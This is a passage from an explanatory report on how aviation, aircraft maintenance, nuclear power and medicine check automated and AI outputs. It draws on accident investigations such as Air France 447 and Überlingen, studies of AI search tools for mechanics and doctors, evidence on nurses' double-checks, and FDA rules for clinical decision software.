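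The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), quotes a 2015 industry document in which pilots had failed to notice 44% of a sample of errors in entering data or using automated systems. Most entries are correct, so unnoticed errors make up a smaller share of all entries. The FAA wants crews to make "reasonableness checks", in which they compare the computer's inputs and outputs with what they roughly expect. Pilots obey a few automated commands at once, such as those from the collision-avoidance system, but they have time to consider whether a route or a take-off weight makes sense. A pilot making these checks will catch large errors but miss plausible ones, like the engineer who would question 600 foot-pounds but not 60.

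### When the autopilot hands back the aircraft

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. About eight minutes before the trouble began, the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls without specific instructions for the stormy area ahead.

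Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds differed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb and lose speed. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speed readings, then noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The BEA judged these calls imprecise but good enough to deal with the immediate problem. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but not enough.

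Within a minute of the disconnection, the aircraft was outside its safe flight limits. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot monitoring briefly took control without the proper callout, and the pilot flying took it back the same way. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Seconds later the warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, because the system ignored its measurements of the wing's angle to the air whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

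The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The speed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

This was at most partly automation bias, because the automation had stopped flying the aircraft and the crew ignored a correct warning. In some simulator experiments, by contrast, pilots have acted on false alerts. The closest sign of automation bias involved the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows a pilot how to steer. It vanished and reappeared several times, and its indications may have persuaded the crew that their actions were right. The BEA lists this among many other factors. The sudden disconnection had shocked both pilots, and no message clearly showed that the measured speeds disagreed.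 The pilots might also have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of flying too fast.

Some of the causes were years old. The industry already knew that this type of probe could ice up, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had studied the problem but decided not to require replacement. Air France first fitted the new model to one of its aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident.

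The BEA also criticised an assumption behind the whole safety system. Designers and regulators had expected a surprised crew to keep control of the aircraft and quickly identify the right procedure. On flight 447 the crew's loss of control and their confusion about the problem made each other worse. In the terms used for human checks, the two failures had high dependence.

The later US guidance tries to keep those skills in use. According to the FAA, airline pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing. It advises airlines to encourage more hand flying when the weather, traffic and the crew's condition allow, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also recommends including surprises in training because pilots know the standard exercises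 too well. US airline pilots must now also practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the situation the crew of flight 447 faced.

### What a mechanic has to follow

A mechanic replacing a brake can usually stop and read the instructions. Under the US rule 14 CFR 43.13, she must use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or its other maintenance instructions, or other methods the FAA accepts. An airline must therefore manage its manuals as controlled documents.

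Airlines must also list required inspection items, which are jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong part, such as work on the flight controls. Under 14 CFR 121.371, the person who did the work may not perform the required inspection. The inspector must have the right training and authorisation, and answers to an inspection unit. A maintenance supervisor who wants the aircraft back in service can't simply overrule the inspector.

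This is close to independent verification at a nuclear plant and has the same weakness when the document is wrong. An inspector who uses the page the mechanic already has open won't notice that the page is for a slightly different brake. For work that is not on the list, the mechanic may be the only person who checks that she had the right page.

### A search tool that writes nothing

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) cites a 2008 estimate that mechanics in maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) spend up to 30% of their working time looking for the right procedure. Manuals can run to tens of thousands of pages, arranged by chapter, system, component and type of work. A mechanic may have to go through four to six levels of headings and then choose between titles as similar as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal".

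Jo, of Inha University in South Korea, built a search tool around the view that the rules require a mechanic to read the certified manual itself, even if a rewritten version means exactly the same. That is slightly stricter than the wording of 43.13, which concerns the methods a mechanic uses rather than what she reads. The difference matters little in practice, because she would have to open the manual to check that a rewritten version had the method right.

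The tool converts each task's title and place in the manual, such as "Landing Gear, Brake System, Gear Brake, Removal", into a vector. It leaves out the procedure's steps because they change more often than the titles. This prevents an old torque value from influencing the ranking, which could happen in the nuclear engineer's search. When a mechanic types a question, the tool finds the 50 closest tasks and passes their titles to a language model. The model may return only a list of numbers that puts those tasks in a better order. If it returns anything else, the tool keeps the original order.

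The mechanic then sees the highest-ranked tasks with their official numbers, looks at a preview and opens the task she wants in the airline's certified viewer. She should not work from the preview, because another AI model copies its text from the manual pages and could get a digit in a torque limit wrong. In a test on 40 Airbus and Boeing manuals, that model got nearly two characters in every hundred wrong, which is still accurate enough for recognising a task.

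In the larger of Jo's two tests of the ranking, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 49,643 queries for 8,229 maintenance and fault-finding tasks on the Boeing 737, some with deliberate typing errors. When one of the best language models did the ranking, the right task came first for 79% of queries and in the top five for 92%. Ordinary keyword search did this for 47% and 73%. Typing errors cut keyword search's top-five score on maintenance tasks from 88% to 63%, while the new tool still reached 89%. A much smaller model did almost as well, so an airline wouldn't need expensive computers. However, GPT-4o was given the official titles when it wrote the queries, so the queries may be easier to match than what mechanics type at work.

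The other test used ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline, who had one to ten years of experience. Jo gave each technician ten official task titles and asked them to search for each task in their own words, once in English and once in Korean. The right task appeared in the top ten results in 179 of 197 searches, or 90.9%, and in the top five in 86.3%. It appeared in the top ten for 95.9% of English searches and 86.0% of Korean ones, because the manuals are in English and many aviation terms have no standard Korean equivalent.

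The average search took 18 seconds, including opening the page to confirm that it was the right one. The technicians estimated that the same search normally took them a little over six minutes, and about 15 minutes early in their careers. Jo calculates a saving of more than 95%, but the calculation relies on the technicians' memory of their usual time. The test was also done in a laboratory with a mock viewer, where nobody was waiting for an aircraft. Even if the technicians had overestimated their usual time threefold, the tool would still have saved most of that time.

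When one technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove", where "L2" is a door position, the tool did not find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". In the larger test, it had trouble with tasks that had almost identical titles but different steps, because it had access only to the titles. It also has no information about which aircraft the mechanic is working on or how far the job has progressed.

Jo's test also did not measure how often a mechanic might choose a plausible but wrong task without realising that the right one was missing from the list. Every technician in the test already knew the task's official title and could tell at once whether the tool had found it, but a mechanic with a leaking brake doesn't have the title.

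### Why a page is easier to check than an answer

If the tool offers a task called "Gear Brake Removal", the mechanic has to check that the task covers her brake on her aircraft. The manual page shows the part, the aircraft it applies to and the revision, which is most of what she needs for the check. She has to open the page anyway to do the job, so checking takes little extra time. If the page shows four bolts and her brake has six, she has a good chance of noticing.

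If the tool writes a paragraph telling her how to remove the brake, she has to check every step and number in it. As with the nuclear engineer's torque limit, she also has to read the original to find anything left out, such as a warning to release the hydraulic pressure first, which makes the summary unnecessary.

A list of pages can still mislead a mechanic. Two procedures may look alike, as the two beacons called "R" did in the aircraft's computer at Cali, and the job may need a second task she didn't think to search for. But she can see the alternatives the tool ranked lower, and she works from the manufacturer's own text.

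### Tools that do write the answer

Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft aircraft, has an assistant called TAMI that searches 60,000 pages covering more than 50 aircraft models and gives mechanics written answers in ordinary language. Microsoft, which supplied the technology, reports in *Textron Aviation enhances maintenance efficiency with Azure AI* (2025) that troubleshooting that used to take up to 20 minutes now takes one or two. A Textron vice president calls the answers "accurate", but the article gives no error rate.

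The US company webAI sells an iPad tool that works without an internet connection and gives the mechanic an answer together with its source page. Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes* reports the company's result from an unnamed European operator with a 34,000-page manual set. The reduction is in the time spent searching for instructions during one engine change, not in the time the engine change itself takes. Showing the page beside the answer makes it much easier for the mechanic to read the actual instruction, though the design doesn't require her to. Working offline is useful in a remote hangar, but someone has to load each new manual revision onto every iPad.

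Neither result can be compared directly with Jo's 18 seconds, because Jo timed single searches for one known task. Troubleshooting involves deciding what is wrong, and an engine change needs many separate instructions. For a fair comparison, mechanics would do the same job with each tool, and researchers would record both the time taken and the mistakes in the finished work.

Airlines discussed these tools in April 2026 at MRO Americas, an industry conference in Orlando. Delta's maintenance division uses AI to help technicians search for information. It has also built an AI agent that collects purchase orders and maintenance records and assembles a whole warranty claim, according to Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO*. An AI tool can reasonably write more freely in a warranty claim, since a mistake there will probably cost money rather than endanger a flight.

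Ryan Kee, a senior vice president at the regional airline CommuteAir, worried that people who always get their answers from a tool might not notice when the information is wrong, because they have never seen anything else. Stephen Snyder, who runs an aviation investment firm, made the related point that future managers need years of ordinary work to become good. Alice Belcher of Delta was less concerned. She said her division had used machine learning for almost a decade, and AI was helping staff reach information they had struggled to find.

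Kee's worry resembles the FAA's concern about pilots who rarely fly by hand. A mechanic who has spent years finding her way through a manual learns which components closely resemble others and which jobs come with a second procedure. This helps her spot a wrong result from an AI tool. Jo's design preserves some of that knowledge because the mechanic still reads the manual, but she no longer has to work through the headings. An airline could borrow the FAA's remedy and have its mechanics find some tasks without the tool when they are not in a hurry.

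### What EASA and the FAA expect of the human

EASA groups AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person who still makes the decisions. At level 2, people and AI work as a team, and the AI may carry out some actions under human direction or supervision. Level 3 covers more advanced automation, up to systems that act without human supervision. Aviation Week reports Kee as saying that EASA's guidance puts fully autonomous decisions at least 10 to 15 years away.

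A maintenance search tool fits best in EASA's level 1, which is divided into helping people take in information and helping them choose what to do. Jo's ranked list helps people take in information. An answer that names the likely cause of a fault and recommends a repair is closer to helping them choose what to do, as NIVA's troubleshooting plans for nuclear plants would be.

In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation and opened it for comment. The proposal sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2, including human oversight. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these requirements to particular parts of aviation. The second proposal matters more for mechanics, because the general requirements don't specify whether a mechanic may read an AI summary before opening the manual.

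The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is also mostly about principles. It treats AI as a tool and keeps responsibility with the people who design and use it. It also separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. A maintenance search tool can change even if its language model doesn't learn in use, because the airline loads new manual revisions and the supplier may replace the model. The airline would have to test the tool again after either change. The roadmap is not a tool qualification either, so it doesn't permit a mechanic to rely on the tool's answer without opening the manual.

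## Who checks the answer when a clinician asks an AI tool?

A mechanic who uses a search tool still has to open the manual to do the job, but a doctor can write a prescription without checking a reference. For example, a general practitioner (GP) might have fifteen minutes with a patient who has an infection and damaged kidneys. She might ask an AI search tool for the dose of an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. The tool might give the usual adult dose and cite six sources, one of which includes a warning that people with poor kidney function need less. If she doesn't see the warning, the patient may take too much.

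At a nuclear plant, a colleague would verify an engineer's number before it went into a design, and in a cockpit the other pilot would check an entry against the chart. The GP usually decides alone, but a pharmacist may question the dose before handing over the tablets. The pharmacist may not know how well the patient's kidneys work.

Medicine also has no exact equivalent of the controlled document. Clinical guidelines describe typical patients, and good doctors sometimes depart from the guidelines, so a colleague who notices that a prescription differs from them can't assume it's an error. Some tasks do get a second check. Surgical teams confirm the patient and the operation before the first cut, and in some countries two radiologists read every screening mammogram. But looking up a dose rarely gets a second check.

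### How many clinicians use these tools

OpenEvidence, probably the best-known AI search tool for doctors, answers clinical questions from the medical literature and gives references. The company estimates that about 40% of US physicians use it, according to Spichak's July 2026 news article *Generalist Versus Specialist*, which links the figure to a January CNBC story about the company's valuation doubling to $12 billion. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* puts the share at about two-thirds but gives no source. Use may have grown between the two articles, or they may count users differently. It is hard to choose between the estimates without knowing whether they count only regular users or anyone who has opened an account.

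EMARKETER reports that 74% of physicians use AI of some kind daily, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. That figure comes from a March 2026 report by Doximity, an online network for doctors that offers its own AI tools and so benefits if doctors think their colleagues already use them. An American Medical Association survey found that more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally. The association represents doctors and doesn't make a search tool, though its journals have licensed articles to OpenEvidence.

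None of these figures measures how often doctors use AI to decide on a treatment, because "AI" also covers software that drafts letters and notes. Some doctors do use AI to look up treatments. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple questions "like a drug dose" and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on tricky cases. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, values OpenEvidence's references but said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient.

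### How trainee GPs say they check

Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training as GPs in south-west Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026). Eight used AI every day and seven several times a week. Most used ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service, generally on their own devices.

Twelve of the 17 trainees said they compared AI answers with guidelines or reference works they already trusted, but only six mentioned checking the sources that the AI cited. This preference makes some sense, because if the GP looks up the antibiotic in a drug reference, she will probably find the kidney warning whether or not the AI tool cited it. But Dreher and colleagues describe these comparisons as a way of dealing with contradictions, so some trainees may make them only when an answer already looks wrong. Those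 trainees might not check the usual adult dose of a common antibiotic, because it doesn't look wrong.

Nine relied on their own medical knowledge to filter the answers. This works best on subjects a doctor already knows well, where the tool is least needed, and one trainee pointed out that noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Six questioned the AI further, which may expose an inconsistency but adds no outside evidence. Twelve had seen false or contradictory output, often invented references, while five had noticed little or none. Those five may have had better luck, asked easier questions or missed some errors.

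Nine of the trainees described forming their own view before using the AI to confirm it. This is better than starting with the AI's answer, because the doctor reaches a conclusion independently, much as a second operator does at a nuclear plant. It works less well if she includes her conclusion in the question, since the model may simply repeat it. Nine trainees also mentioned a false sense of security from AI answers.

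Several trainees used the AI in place of a colleague. One explained that "in the hospital you just call the senior physician", whereas a GP is often alone. Seven thought this isolation and the breadth of general practice made GPs more likely to accept an answer uncritically. Three admitted that AI output had come close to swaying them strongly.

These numbers reflect what people brought up in conversation, so a trainee who didn't mention cited sources may still open them sometimes. The 17 were volunteers from 48 people the researchers contacted. Nobody watched them at work, which matters because studies of nurses have found large differences between the checks hospitals require and those nurses perform.

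### When two nurses check a medicine

If the GP's patient goes into hospital and needs the antibiotic through a vein, a second person may check it. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals* found that 97% of responding hospitals required this for injected chemotherapy, 85% for other drugs given into a vein and 83% for children's doses. Practice varies a good deal, even for vulnerable newborns. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that 24 had no second check when staff prepared drugs.

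In an independent double check, the hospital version of a nuclear plant's independent verification, two nurses separately compare the medicine with the prescription and the patient. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "Five units of insulin, all right?" The second nurse is then likely to see five units.

Hospitals may require independent double checks but get checks in which nurses share information. In 2016 observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required independent double checks for 3,563 of those doses and explained the procedure step by step, but the nurses did only 36 independent checks. In a later summary, *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Hospital + Healthcare), the researchers wrote that nurses shared information in 93% of the checks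 and that double-checking was not associated with fewer or less serious errors. Where the policy required a check, doses that were double-checked had 72 errors per 100 and the rest had 71. These rates are so high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

For another 1,577 doses, such as creams and vitamins, the nurses could choose whether to double-check. They double-checked 416, which had 29 errors per 100 doses, against 37 for the others. A nurse who asks for help because something bothers her may get a more careful check than one who needs a second signature. But the two groups of doses may also have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better.

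Nurses have practical reasons for cutting the check short. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free second nurse hindered double-checking. Some nurses also thought the medicine posed little risk. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation in children's units, calls the primed checks there "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

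#### The dispute over the evidence

A 2012 review found too little evidence to support or reject double-checking, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reached much the same conclusion from 13 studies. Of the three studies they rated as good quality, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

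The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, disagreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. By ISMP's count, all seven studies that had tested the question found fewer errors with double-checking, including the two good ones, though it accepted that many were weak. ISMP advised doing fewer checks but doing them properly, keeping them for the drugs and tasks most likely to cause a disaster, and considering barcode scanning and other physical or software barriers first. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, since a hospital that demands thousands of checks a day is likely to get the Sydney result.

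Neither side had a good test of independent double-checking until the trial *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* appeared in March 2026. The researchers planted errors in the medicines that 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave during simulated shifts. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%.

This is less than we would expect from two independent checks. A single nurse missed about 34% of the errors. If a second nurse caught two-thirds of what the first missed, the pair would catch about 89%. Some errors are probably hard for everyone to spot, so two nurses tend to miss the same ones. The trial also found that people made less effort when they knew someone else would check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

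Only experienced nurses benefited, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses had a detection rate of 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Independent checking also added about five minutes for each set of medicines, and the researchers concluded that it may be unsuitable as a universal rule.

Britain may now cut back on routine double-checking of medicines by nurses. ISRCTN's *Safe administration of medicines intervention* (2026), a trial registration, describes a study in three English hospital trusts that aims to do this and support nurses in checking safely alone. It estimates that double-checking costs the National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year, and notes that waiting for a second nurse can delay urgent medicines.

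Even a perfect double check would probably not save the patient with damaged kidneys. Two nurses who compare the syringe with the prescription will confirm that it contains the dose the doctor ordered, just as two operators can confirm that a valve's position matches their line-up sheet when the sheet is wrong. ISMP wants checkers to also ask whether the drug and dose are appropriate for the patient. A nurse who does this might well catch the mistake, but only if she knows about the kidney damage and has time to think about it.

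### When US law leaves the checking to the clinician

The doctor's own review also helps decide whether a US regulator examines the software. Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out the four criteria. To qualify, a maker must intend its software to meet all of them:

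1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
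4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the FDA reads the law. The current version, dated 29 January, made a small correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance.

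The January revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives only one recommendation. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes a "more hands-off approach" that lets more products reach the market without FDA review.

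The new policy suits software built for one decision, because its maker can work out beforehand when only one option is appropriate. An AI search tool writes a new answer to whatever a doctor types, so its maker can't do this for every question.

The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions more strictly. It does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task meets the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the software's advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. The agency also cites automation bias, which it says gets worse when people must act quickly.

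#### Where AI search tools fit

None of the guidance's examples mentions a generative AI search tool. The closest exempt examples are software that matches a patient's details to clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed papers, provided that it allows independent review. A tool that works only with text from journals and guidelines therefore has a good case for meeting the first two criteria. The case is weaker for a tool that also searches ordinary web pages, because the FDA expects information to come from sources that medicine recognises and accepts. If a tool also analyses skin photographs, that function fails the first criterion.

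The exemption covers only software for professionals. Whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so a general chatbot such as ChatGPT doesn't become one when a doctor asks it for a dose.

### Does a list of citations meet the test?

A bare list of citations probably isn't enough to meet the criterion. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails because the doctor can't get the full study reports and the software doesn't show which studies best match her patient. A similar program for cancer drugs passes because it provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each study, explains how it chose the studies and identifies the closest matches. By this reasoning, an AI search tool that cites papers a doctor can't open would have trouble meeting the criterion.

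The FDA also recommends that software give the date or version of any guideline it uses and point out missing information about the patient. A good tool would have told the GP that the dose depends on kidney function and that she hadn't entered the patient's, which would have helped her more than another citation.

However, the law concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, and doesn't require the doctor to review anything. A maker could provide every document the FDA recommends and meet the criterion even if doctors almost never opened one. In its examples of software that meets the criterion, the FDA assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the sources.

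The GP may have the training to check the sources but not the time. Her question is not urgent in the FDA's sense, since the patient could safely wait an hour for the answer. But if she needs two minutes to open each of the six sources and find the relevant passage, she will spend 12 of her 15 minutes checking them. The sepsis alarm fails the test because nobody has time to review its basis. She has no time either, yet her search tool could pass, so a list of citations can meet the wording of the test without achieving its purpose.

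In the law's defence, the FDA can't set the length of appointments, and a doctor who lacks time can check one authoritative source instead of six. Toolmakers can make this easier. The guidance advises them not to overload the user and to put the information most relevant to the decision first. If the tool showed the official label's sentence about kidneys beside the dose, the GP could read it in a few seconds.

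### What medical boards and accreditors ask

State boards license doctors in the United States. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, recommended in April 2024 that boards hold doctors responsible for how they use AI. It said a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason for it, and one who uses AI but chooses a different treatment should record why. Having to record a reason awkwardly makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing with it.

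The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to decide who is in charge of AI, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor how well they work, train staff and report safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. It works best for tools the hospital has bought, because a hospital can hardly monitor a free app on a doctor's own phone, and most of the German trainees used AI that way.

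The rules are clearer for medical notes, which many doctors now draft with software that listens to the consultation. In hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, federal rules require the person responsible for the care to authenticate each entry in the record, usually with an electronic signature. A clinician must therefore review and sign an AI-drafted note before it becomes her entry.

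A doctor can check a visit note drafted by software more easily than a dose, because she was in the room and can compare the draft with what she remembers. If the note names the wrong knee, she will probably notice. Her memory is less reliable at the end of the day, when she may have twenty drafts to sign. If a patient mentioned that penicillin gives him a rash and the software left it out, nothing in the draft will remind the doctor, and the next person to prescribe him an antibiotic may rely on that note.

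## When do these fields let automation act without a human check?

Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have each dropped the human check for some automation after testing it on one narrow job. A US clinic may use an eye-screening system whose results no doctor reviews, although a doctor must still review an AI-drafted visit note before signing it. A protection system can shut down a reactor without the operators' approval. Pilots must follow a collision warning even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite.

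### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor protection system measures conditions such as coolant pressure and temperature. If one crosses a preset limit, the system trips the reactor, usually by dropping control rods into the core within a few seconds to stop the chain reaction. The NRC's General Design Criteria require US plants to do this automatically. Operators can also trip the reactor with a switch, but an automatic trip doesn't need their approval.

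A typical system has four separate sensors for each important measurement and trips the reactor when any two of them cross the limit, so one broken sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. In many reactors electric power holds the rods above the core, and they fall into it if the power fails. Engineers set each limit by calculating how quickly an accident would develop, and plant staff test the equipment regularly. An unnecessary trip costs the owner some electricity sales and puts some strain on the plant, while a missed one could damage the core.

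The tests matter because the automation can fail too. On 25 February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open when the protection system signalled a trip. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators then found that the automatic trip had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor at almost the same moment. In response, the NRC required plants to review every unplanned trip and improve how they tested and maintained the breakers.

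At Salem, the operators were a useful backup because they could shut down the reactor when the automation failed to. But people can do harm when they overrule automation that is working. During the Three Mile Island accident, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but a misleading water level reading made the operators think the reactor had too much water. They cut back the flow, and part of the core melted.

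### Obeying a collision warning

Airliners have a last line of defence against collisions called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report details such as altitude. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses a manoeuvre. The software projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they are likely to pass too close, it first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "descend".

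To choose the advisory, the software calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would take the aircraft, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, one system chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not descend", so the aircraft move apart.

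The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A pilot still moves the controls but isn't supposed to work out whether "descend" is right. EASA warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory, so looking out of the window would be a poor check.

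It took decades to gather the evidence for this rule. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, reports that prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters but would have given too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports. Airlines later carried early versions of TCAS on scheduled flights with the displays hidden from the crew. Trained observers could see what the system would have advised without any pilot acting on it.

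Developers also used radar data to model how aircraft behave near one another, then tested TCAS in simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advisories.

#### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a delayed Airbus on a different radio frequency at the next workstation. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Because of maintenance work, the remaining controller's screen didn't show the usual conflict warning, and his direct phone lines had been down for most of the previous 15 minutes. A controller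 in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him but couldn't get through.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to do so. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed his advisory. The Tupolev's crew continued to descend, although the co-pilot questioned this twice. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

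The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, and followed the controller. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, which made this choice more reasonable. The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. But the controller didn't know what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, and he missed the message.

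A crew that overrules TCAS also disrupts a manoeuvre coordinated between two aircraft. If the Tupolev had climbed as advised while the Boeing descended, they would have moved apart. The BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow an advisory whether a controller's contrary instruction comes before, during or after it.

Katz and colleagues say the design of TCAS was also a factor, because its rules can work badly when people behave very differently than expected. A newer system, ACAS Xa, takes more account of uncertainty about what pilots will do. Europe approved it in March 2025.

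Pilots still don't always follow TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The share of correct responses depended on the type of advisory and on how the researchers judged a correct response, and at its lowest was only about a third. The vertical distance between the aircraft increased after correct responses and decreased after incorrect ones. The 62-fold reduction in risk is therefore what TCAS could achieve if every pilot followed it, and the reduction in actual flights is probably smaller.

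### Screening for eye disease without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. No doctor has to interpret the photographs, which are taken in an ordinary clinic. The system recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything wrong, and many people with diabetes miss the regular eye examinations they should have.

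The evidence came from a trial of 900 people at ten US primary care sites, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018. The developers fixed the software before the trial began. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes operated the cameras after a few hours' training, as they would in normal use. Specialists at an independent reading centre then judged more detailed images of the same eyes.

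Before the trial, the researchers set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears). IDx-DR achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

It therefore missed about one in eight people with more than mild disease. The FDA accepted this partly because later examinations can catch its errors. An eye specialist will find the mistake if the system wrongly refers someone, and the next test should give another chance to find disease it missed, which usually progresses slowly. A patient who would otherwise have had no examination is still better off.

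The authorisation also has limits. Clinics shouldn't use IDx-DR on pregnant patients, for example, or on people who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result, and the staff must take new ones or refer the patient.

### Replacing one of two mammogram readers

Sweden normally has two radiologists read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of this work. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Most mammograms scored low enough for the AI to replace the second reader, but a radiologist still read every one.

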